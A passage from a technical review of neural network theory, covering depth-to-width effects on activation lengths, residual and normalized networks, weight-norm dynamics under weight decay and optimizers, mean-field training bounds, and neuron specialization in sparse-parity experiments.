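Gradients at the start of training follow the same law. Hanin and Nica show that it describes how strongly a ReLU network's output responds to a small change in its input. At β = 5, the squared response is a twelfth of the average in a typical network and many times the average in a few. Training algorithms depend on such responses, so this is a form of the vanishing and exploding gradient problem, and choosing σ_w² = 2 cannot remove it.

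The random length also makes the outputs non-Gaussian. Given the last hidden layer, each output is Gaussian with variance q_{L+1}, so its kurtosis over random networks is 3(1 + 5/N)^L, or about 390 for N = L = 100. All outputs share the same random variance, and the correlation between the squares of two outputs approaches 1/3 as L/N grows. Depth alone produces this mixture of Gaussians here, even though the weights are Gaussian. Heavy-tailed weights produce a similar mixture in very wide networks.

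### Finite-width bounds and simulations

Hanin's theorem for fixed depth also bounds the k-th moment of a layer average's deviation from its mean by a constant times N^(−⌈k/2⌉). The constant depends on the depth, so the bound gives no guarantee when depth grows with width. For general activations at criticality, Hanin finds that the leading relative variance is proportional to L/N, with a factor that depends on the activation.

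Hanin and Nica's bounds cover the joint limit. They show that the cumulative distribution of the log squared length differs from the Gaussian one by at most a constant times (sum of 1/N² over layers)^(1/5). With equal widths and a fixed ratio L/N, this bound falls only as N^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times the width. Their bound on the moments is much tighter. It gives the k-th moment of the squared length as exp(βk(k−1)/2), with an error in the exponent of order L/N². This formula holds only while k(k−1)/2 is smaller than the narrowest width.

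*Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) derives rates of convergence to the Gaussian limit that depend explicitly on depth, width and other settings. It obtains a Gaussian limit when L/N tends to zero, and describes the limit as a mixture of Gaussians when L/N is fixed and positive.

Simulations agree with the log-normal law at moderate sizes. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) keeps the width at 100 and raises the depth from 1 to 50. The outputs move steadily away from the Gaussian prediction but still follow a Gaussian multiplied by a log-normal factor. At depth 50, β is 2.5 and the median squared length is about 29 per cent of the mean.

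### Residual connections

Most modern deep networks have residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, analyzed such networks with ReLU activations and again found a log-normal length governed by the ratio L/N. In their main simulations, they multiplied the input and output each by 1/√2 before adding them, which keeps the expected squared length nearly constant.

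Residual connections create a new source of variation because they make the activations of successive layers similar. A layer with unusually many active neurons tends to be followed by another, so the layers' random factors no longer vary independently. On average, slightly fewer than half of the neurons are active, and this bias also compounds over the layers. To derive the law for standard residual networks, Li and colleagues had to assume a conjecture, supported by their simulations, about the directions of the activations.

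They then gave each neuron a random sign that determines whether it responds to positive or negative inputs. This makes the activation patterns of different layers independent, and they proved the law for these "balanced" networks without relying on the conjecture. With equal depth and width, the random length multiplies the variance of a squared output by about 250 in the standard network and about 10 in the balanced one. The factor is e⁵, or about 150, for a ReLU network without residual connections, so residual connections with fixed weights can make the problem worse.

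The log-normal predictions closely matched simulations with 100 and 200 neurons per layer. The infinite-width prediction was already noticeably wrong when the number of layers was one-tenth the number of neurons per layer.

Shrinking each layer's contribution as the network gets deeper works much better. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) studies the linear update

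Y_l = Y_{l−1} + W_l Y_{l−1}/√L,

where the entries of W_l have variance 1/N. One layer multiplies the squared length by 1 + 2g/√(LN) + s/L, where g is a standard Gaussian and s is close to 1 in wide networks. The mean of this factor is 1 + 1/L, so the expected squared length grows to at most e times its initial value. The variance is about 4/(LN). Adding it over L layers gives 4/N, which does not depend on L. For N = L = 100, the squared length has a relative standard deviation of about 20 per cent, and its median is within about 2 per cent of the mean. In the linear network without residual connections, the median is 37 per cent of the mean.

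This calculation explains why the limits of infinite width and infinite depth commute before training, and the 2026 paper extends the result to training of the residual weights. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) uses the same 1/√L scaling and finds that, as depth grows, the activations follow a random process driven by Brownian motion, plus a correction from feature learning. In its experiments, the best learning rate barely changes as layers are added. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) notes that 1/√L is a boundary case. With this scaling, each layer contributes order 1/L to the variance, whereas with any stronger reduction the layers' total contribution vanishes.

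Width still matters with this scaling. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (2022) studies the extreme case of one neuron per layer, where 4/N is 4. The activation follows a geometric Brownian motion, and its final value is log-normal if it starts above zero. The paper compares this distribution with 5,000 simulated networks of depth 100, and reports a poor fit at depth 5.

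### Normalization and shaped activations

Another remedy is to rescale the activations. Dividing them all by one constant can restore their average length, but Li and colleagues point out that this does not remove the differences in length between inputs. Batch normalization divides by a spread estimated from a batch of inputs, and a few very long activation vectors can distort that estimate.

Rescaling each input's activations separately fixes their length in every layer, but not how the network responds to small changes in the input. Suppose a linear network receives two nearly identical inputs, and their activations are rescaled to length √N after every layer. Each layer then multiplies the squared angle between them by a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, one from the difference between the inputs and one from the rescaling. The logarithm of this ratio has a variance of about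 4/N, twice that for the squared length without normalization. Over all the layers of a network with N = L = 100, one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in the angle. A theory of a normalized network can therefore treat the lengths as constants but still has to account for random angles and gradients.

In a deep ReLU network at criticality, the infinite-width theory predicts that all inputs end up pointing in the same direction, so the network can't distinguish them. Hanin describes shaped activations, which address this by becoming more nearly linear as the network widens. The shaped tanh is √N·tanh(z/√N), and the shaped ReLU is z plus a multiple of max(0, z)/√N. Each layer then changes the angles between inputs only slightly, and the total change over L layers depends on L/N.

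With shaping, the lengths and overlaps of the activations remain random and follow a stochastic differential equation with l/N as the time variable. Because the shaped ReLU is almost linear, the squared length of the activations gains a relative variance of about 2/N per layer instead of 5/N. At N = L = 100, this raises the median squared length from 8 to roughly 37 per cent of the mean. A theory of such a network treats the lengths as random variables rather than constants.

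### Transformers

Each transformer layer has one residual branch for attention, which moves information between positions in a text, and another for a small fully connected network, or MLP. *Sliding Networks* (2026) analyzes residual structures that include these MLP branches. When width and depth grow together, the activations before training follow a Gaussian random walk through the layers, with independent steps. A Gaussian limit has no random overall scale, so the log-normal factor disappears. The activations in the residual stream remain jointly Gaussian during training with SGD or Muon, but generally not with the widely used Adam algorithm.

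Attention needs its own theory because its outputs depend on how similar the activations at different positions are. *Don't be lazy* (2025), which proposes a way of scaling deep transformers, cites work on a "shaped transformer" that extends the idea of shaping to attention.

Language models also tend to be much wider than they are deep. A plain ReLU network with 12 layers and a width of 768, the proportions of Oskin's small transformers, would have β = 0.08, and its median squared length would be only 4 per cent below the mean. Random variation in length is therefore a modest problem here, even without residual connections.

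### Errors in the mean itself

Random errors partly cancel between layers, but systematic ones do not. If each factor varies independently by 1 per cent around a mean of 1, the product of 100 factors varies by about 10 per cent. If each factor has a mean of 1.01 and the theory assumes 1, the predicted product is too small by a factor of 2.7.

A curved length map produces such an error even when the theory uses the right weight variance. For tanh the map curves downward, so by Jensen's inequality a fluctuating length gives a smaller average in the next layer than a constant length would. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* finds that at criticality this lowers the mean squared length after l layers by a fraction l/(3N), or about 3 per cent after 10 layers of 100 neurons. Multiplying the weight variance by 1 + 2/(3N) removes most of the shift. For ReLU the map is linear, so fluctuations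 do not shift the mean.

Reusing the same weights has a far larger effect. A recurrent network applies one weight matrix at every step of a sequence, so its factors are not independent. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, derived an exact formula for the mean squared length in linear recurrent networks with complex Gaussian weights. In units of the infinite-width value, the mean after k steps is

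N/((k+1)(k+2)) · [(1 + 1/N)(1 + 2/N)…(1 + (k+1)/N) − (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)…(1 − (k+1)/N)].

For N = 100, this is 1.05 after 10 steps, 9 after 30 steps and about 10¹⁵ after 100 steps. The infinite-width theory therefore fails for a recurrent network once the number of steps is comparable to √N, whereas for a feedforward network it fails at a depth comparable to N. The two architectures have the same length recursion at infinite width, so the theory predicts the same lengths for both. Real Gaussian weights give a mean at least as large, and in Seleznova's simulations recurrent ReLU networks grew even faster than linear ones.

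Training can also move the mean of every factor, as in the four-layer ReLU network of Baglioni and colleagues. Its depth-to-width ratio is 0.001, so random errors are negligible, but a small ratio does not keep the factors near their prior mean.

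## Norms during training, and neurons that depart from the average

Weight norms change during training even if the data have no effect on them. Most training methods shrink the weights a little at each step and move them at random, and these two effects balance at a norm that may differ from the initial one. Learning changes the norms further, and can change those of a few neurons much more than the rest.

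### Weight decay and noise

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With random noise added and no data, a neuron's weight vector follows

dw = −γw dt + √(2T/d) dB,

where γ is the strength of the decay, T is the strength of the noise, and B is Brownian motion in d dimensions, the limit of many small independent random steps. In a short time dt, the decay changes |w|² by −2γ|w|² dt, and the noise adds 2T/d times dt on average in each of the d directions. The mean squared norm m therefore obeys

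m′ = −2γm + 2T.

It approaches T/γ, and its distance from this value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(2γ) units of time.

Independent Gaussian weights stay independent and Gaussian under this process, because each weight is always its shrunken initial value plus Gaussian noise. The relative standard deviation of |w|² therefore stays at √(2/d) even as the mean changes. If the mean starts at 0.5 and T/γ is 0.25, the mean falls by half, but for neurons with 150 inputs the relative spread stays at 11.5 per cent. In practice, the noise comes from the random choice of training examples and is stronger in some directions than in others, so its effective dimension replaces d in the formula for the equilibrium spread.

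The prior mean in a Langevin theory is the equilibrium value T/γ, which can differ from the value at initialization. Göring and colleagues choose the weight decay, given the noise, so that the two are equal.

Data add a force −∇ℓ, where ℓ is the suitably scaled loss as a function of this neuron's weights. At equilibrium,

m = (T − E[w·∇ℓ])/γ.

The term w·∇ℓ measures how the loss responds when w gets longer, so the norm keeps its prior mean only if this response averages to zero. The average is zero when the network rescales each neuron's pre-activations, as in batch normalization, because the length of w then has no effect on the loss. In the grokking network, a longer weight vector helps the aligned neurons fit the target, so their average response is not zero.

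### Norms set by the optimizer

Developers of large language models often train with AdamW, an algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Each weight then moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, however large or small its gradient is. Suppose that successive steps are unrelated. The random movement adds η² to the average squared weight at each step, and weight decay of strength λ removes a fraction 2ηλ of it. The two balance when

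average of w_j² = η/(2λ).

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the typical weight is 0.039, and weights take about 1/(2ηλ), or 17,000, steps to approach this value. Weights that start at 0.02 would nearly double, so the squared norm would almost quadruple even if the network learned nothing.

Ordinary gradient descent with batch normalization behaves differently. The gradient is perpendicular to w and its length is inversely proportional to |w|, so we can write it as G/|w|. The same balance now gives

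|w|² = G√(η/(2λ)).

If G varies by 30 per cent between neurons, the squared norm does too, whatever the dimension. The AdamW formula does not contain G, so AdamW tends to give the neurons of a layer similar norms.

Both formulas omit the persistent part of the gradient, which points the same way for many steps and makes the vector longer. They also assume a constant learning rate. Under AdamW, cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the equilibrium value of |w|² to a tenth, but |w|² then approaches that value ten times more slowly. The norms at the end of training may therefore reflect a learning rate from much earlier.

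### Equations for online learning

In online learning, the network sees each example only once. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla published equations that describe how the norms and overlaps of a two-layer network change during such training. A single linear neuron shows how the equations work.

Let the inputs be independent standard Gaussians, and let the label be w*·x plus noise of variance s², with |w*| = 1. After each example, the neuron adds (η/d)·e·x to its weights, where e is the label minus the output w·x. One step changes r = |w|² by

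(2η/d)·e·(w·x) + (η²/d²)·e²·|x|².

In high dimension |x|² is close to d, so the concentration of the input's norm simplifies the second term. Each step changes r by an amount of order 1/d. Over d steps the average changes add up to something of order 1, while the random parts partly cancel and leave only about 1/√d. With time t measured in multiples of d steps, the overlap m = w·w* and the squared norm follow

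m′ = η(1 − m),

r′ = 2η(m − r) + η²(1 − 2m + r + s²).

The overlap approaches 1, and the squared norm perpendicular to w*, r − m², approaches ηs²/(2 − η). For s = 1 this limit is 0.05 at η = 0.1, 0.33 at η = 0.5 and 3 at η = 1.5. At η = 2 and above, the norm grows without limit. The limit does not depend on the initial norm. The norm varies little between runs at any stable learning rate, but when s = 1, a neuron that starts with r = 0.5 returns to a perpendicular squared norm of 0.5 only if η = 2/3.

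In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that such equations are correct for a fixed number of hidden neurons. The paper considers one network, the student, trained on the outputs of another, the teacher. Up to any fixed time t, the expected error in the norms and overlaps is at most C(t)/√d. The proof requires independent Gaussian inputs and a bounded activation function with bounded first and second derivatives. In a test with 784 inputs, a single training run followed the predicted loss closely.

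Their experiments also show neurons in the same layer becoming different from one another. For a long time, all student neurons have about the same overlap with every teacher neuron, and the loss stays on a plateau. Then the student neurons specialize, each matching one teacher neuron, and the loss drops. If the student has more neurons than the teacher and the output weights are fixed, the surplus neurons of an error-function network behave as if they were matching teacher neurons with zero weights, and retain only noise from the labels.

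For a small learning rate η, a surplus neuron has a squared norm of ηs²/2 in the equations, in units where a teacher neuron has a squared norm of about 1. With the paper's settings of η = 0.05 and s = 0.01, this is 0.0000025. If the student has five neurons and the teacher has two, the mean squared norm of the student's neurons is about 0.4, but two of them have squared norms near 1 and three have squared norms near 0. In the same experiment with ReLU networks, however, all five student neurons kept some overlap with the teacher.

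### Keeping the irrelevant weights as one number

A theory can represent the weights that do not matter for the task by a single variable without fixing its value. Mei and colleagues do this for a network that classifies points from two Gaussian clouds with the same center. One cloud is wider than the other in some directions, and they are equally wide in the rest.

If the initial weights have no preferred direction, symmetry reduces the state of each neuron to two numbers, the length of w within the informative directions and its length within the uninformative ones. Within each group, the weights stay uniformly distributed in direction throughout training. The equation for a distribution in d dimensions therefore becomes an equation for a distribution in two. Mei and colleagues compare this reduced equation with simulations using 800 neurons and 320 inputs. Both lengths can change during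 training and can differ between neurons.

The network provably gets close to the lowest possible loss with a number of neurons that does not depend on d and a number of examples proportional to d. But the proof requires the initial lengths |w| to follow a fixed distribution with bounded density as d grows. Gaussian weights don't meet this condition, because their lengths concentrate around a single value and the peak of the density grows like √d.

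In this problem, concentrated norms make learning harder to guarantee, probably because neurons with the same two lengths move together. In high dimension, these neurons all have the same average activation on a given cloud, so the layer has only two adjustable numbers to match the labels of both clouds. Neurons with different lengths can take different paths.

Describing learning on structured inputs requires tracking more than two lengths. For inputs with covariance matrix C, the rate of change of wᵀCw under gradient descent involves wᵀC²w, whose own rate of change involves wᵀC³w, and so on. If C is the identity matrix, all these quantities equal |w|². In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) study phase retrieval, the task of recovering a vector from measurements that lose their sign. Two variables describe the whole course of learning when the inputs are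 independent and have equal variance, but a power-law covariance leads to an infinite hierarchy of coupled equations.

### How long the guarantees last

These results hold for limited training times, and some also require small learning rates. For networks with fixed output weights, Mei and colleagues bound the error in the predicted loss by a constant times

e^(Kt)·[√(log N/N) + √((d + log N)ε)],

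where ε is the step size and K depends on the regularity of the data and the activation function. The required width does not depend on d, but the step size must be much smaller than 1/d.

Because of the exponential factor, the width needed to keep the same error bound grows quickly with t. If K = 1, the leading constant is 1 and the step size is negligible, a network with a million neurons has an error bound of 0.55 at t = 5. Keeping that bound at t = 10 takes about 40 billion neurons. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it. When training uses both weight decay and noise and also updates the output weights, the bound grows doubly exponentially in t, and the width has to be much larger than d.

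Arnaboldi and colleagues use a bound on how far the norms and overlaps deviate from their deterministic limit. They assume the norms stay bounded, and suggest checking this in simulations or enforcing it with weight decay. If the learning rate is very small, the limiting equations do not contain the dimension d. The dimension then matters only through the initial overlaps, which are of order 1/√d.

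Because those initial overlaps are small, the error bound may become too large to be useful before learning speeds up. An overlap that grows like e^(at) takes a time of ln d/(2a) to reach order 1. By then, an error bound proportional to e^(Ct)/√d has grown to order d^((C/a − 1)/2), which is small in high dimension only if C is less than a. Over any fixed period, the bound does stay small in high dimension.

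Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks*, pair each neuron of a wide network with one that starts from the same point and follows the mean-field equations. Over a fixed training time, the weights of the two differ by an amount of order 1/√N. The result assumes gradient descent without noise or sampling of examples. Each neuron stays close to its own predicted path, but the paths of different neurons can still lead to very different norms.

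The papers measure time and learning rates in different units, so the table compares only the form of the bounds.

| Result | Quantities it follows | Condition on the learning rate | Error after time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldt and colleagues | Norms and overlaps, fixed number of neurons | Fixed as d grows | C(t)/√d |
| Arnaboldi and colleagues | Norms and overlaps | η/N stays bounded | e^(Ct)·√(η/(Nd)) |
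| Mei and colleagues, fixed output weights | Loss | Much smaller than 1/d | Grows like e^(Kt) |
| Pham and Nguyen | Individual weights | Continuous-time limit | C(t)/√N |

None of these bounds extends to equilibrium, the state that a Langevin theory describes. When the decay is weak, the time to reach equilibrium grows like 1/γ, which makes a bound containing e^(Kt) too large to be useful.

### Nine neurons out of 512

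Göring and colleagues measured what happens to individual neurons in networks trained close to equilibrium. Their main task is sparse parity. Each input has d = 35 entries of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k = 4 of them. Knowing any three entries doesn't help predict the label, so a network has to find all four that determine it.

They trained ReLU networks with N = 512 hidden neurons by Langevin dynamics, on between 10 and 10,000 examples and at seven noise levels. Their main comparisons use a noise parameter of κ = 0.005, where κ² acts as the variance of the label noise. Their learning rates and weight decay imply that the longest runs lasted about 24 relaxation times, each 1/(2γ), at this noise level, but only a quarter of one at the lowest noise, κ = 0.0005. Runs that short would not have brought the directions that the data leave free to equilibrium, although those directions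 started with their equilibrium distribution.

With 100 examples, no neuron correlated notably with the target. With 1,000 examples, the network had passed a transition, after which 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target. In these nine, the weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than those on the other 31. Most of the other neurons stayed near their initial state.

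The plain mean-field theory predicts roughly where this transition occurs as the number of examples or the noise changes. After the transition, the test error of the trained networks falls steeply, but the theory predicts only a slow decline.

The numerical solution samples the complete 35-dimensional weight vector, so the vector's length is free to change and a fixed norm can't explain this failure. Göring and colleagues attribute the failure to averaging over neurons. In a real network, every neuron responds to the same remaining error, but a neuron that happens to be better aligned receives a stronger push and aligns further. This reduces the error that drives the other neurons, and weight decay then dominates their movement. The mean-field theory leaves out this competition because it assigns all neurons the same distribution.

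They offer this explanation as a hypothesis. It needs qualifying, because a shared distribution can still describe a few unusual neurons if it has a small second peak, as in the mixed phase of the grokking theory. The plain theory fails on sparse parity because the tails of its distribution are too thin.

### A separate variance for each input

The repair gives each input j its own penalty. Under the usual prior, every weight has precision d/σ_w², where precision means the inverse of the variance. Göring and colleagues replace this common value with an adjustable precision ρ_j for each input, a method that statisticians call automatic relevance determination. With σ_w = 1, the theory solves

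ρ_j = (α_0 + N/2) / (α_0/d + (N/2)·⟨w_j²⟩)

together with the equations for the neurons. Here ⟨w_j²⟩ is the average squared weight on input j, and α_0 sets how strongly the precisions stick to their initial value d.

If the data enlarge the weights on an input, that input's precision falls, which weakens the penalty and lets the weights grow further. This feedback is strong at the paper's settings of N = 512 and α_0 = 4. If the data keep ⟨w_j²⟩ 1 per cent above 1/ρ_j, the value that the penalty alone would give, the solution of the equation is ρ_j = 0.36d, and the average squared weight is 2.8 times its original value. If the excess is 1.6 per cent or more, the equation has no positive solution, and the weights grow until the data term stops them.

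The extended theory closely reproduces the test error of the trained networks across sample sizes and noise levels. It also reproduces the heavy tails in the distribution of the relevant weights and a range in which moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. Göring and colleagues found similar agreement on a second task, in which the label depends on one direction in an 18-dimensional input.

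The trained networks, however, have no adjustable penalties, and their weight decay is the same for every input throughout training. The precisions imitate an effect of the interactions between neurons. All neurons share these precisions, but the large relevant weights in the network belong mainly to nine neurons. Göring and colleagues say the method may suit sparse tasks best, and they have not extended it to deeper networks.

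### The change in critical noise

Learning begins when the noise κ² falls below a critical level κ_c². To calculate this level, Göring and colleagues let the k relevant weights grow to a common size α, which the prior penalizes by Cα²/2. When C is large, the benefit of fitting the data outweighs the penalty once κ² falls below a value proportional to 1/√C.

Under the usual prior, C = dk/σ_w², and κ_c² is of order 1/√(dk). With adjustable precisions, the relevant ρ_j can fall from order d to order 1, which makes C of order k and κ_c² of order 1/√k. These orders of magnitude omit a factor that depends only on k and falls from 0.25 at k = 4 to 0.16 at k = 8. For the experiment's values of d, k and N, the full formula gives κ_c = 0.030 with the usual prior, and 0.071 if each relevant precision falls to 1.

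The proof assumes unlimited data and an early break in symmetry. After a number of iterations that does not grow with d, the average squared weight on every relevant input must exceed that on every irrelevant one by a constant independent of d. Under the prior, every average squared weight is σ_w²/d, so in high dimension this gap is much larger than the weights' prior scale, although Göring and colleagues describe it as very small. The relevant weights must already have grown to order 1, which brings C down to order k. The theorem therefore shows that the threshold no longer depends on d once this gap exists, but not how the gap arises from a symmetric start.

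The calculation also sets all the irrelevant weights to zero, the opposite extreme from fixing their norm at its prior mean. With those weights at zero, a neuron with four relevant weights of typical prior size, 0.17 each, has a correlation of 0.042 with the target. If the 31 irrelevant weights instead keep their prior norm, their contribution to the pre-activation smooths out the kink of the ReLU, and the correlation is more than a hundred times smaller. The formula for κ_c² therefore describes neurons whose irrelevant weights have already gone to zero. The numerical comparisons with trained networks do not use this simplification.

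According to two summaries of work presented in 2026, standard mean-field theory follows only first moments of the weight distribution, so it misses the growing difference between relevant and irrelevant weights (Göring, Nam and colleagues, *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*; Göring, Mingard and colleagues, *Weight Anisotropy in Mean-Field Theory*).

### Whether the mean norm describes a layer

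In the simulations of Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, individual weight norms stayed close to the layer's average. In the sparse-parity networks of Göring and colleagues, nearly all neurons may still have norms close to a common value, but the nine that learned the task do not.

The mean squared norm can change little even when a few neurons grow a lot. Suppose the nine aligned neurons have ten times the squared norm of the other 503, which still average 1. The mean over the layer rises only to 1.16, well within the 24 per cent relative standard deviation that the squared norm of a neuron with 35 Gaussian weights has under the prior. The median barely moves. The change is obvious in the relative standard deviation across the layer, which rises from 24 to about 108 per cent.

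A large spread in norms can come from unequal gradients rather than learning, as in ordinary gradient descent with batch normalization. A neuron can also shift weight from irrelevant directions to relevant ones without changing its total norm. It is therefore more informative to plot each neuron's squared norm along the relevant directions against its squared norm along all the others. For sparse parity this takes two sums of squares per neuron, one over 4 weights and one over 31. In a language model the relevant directions are usually unknown, and one would have to find them first.
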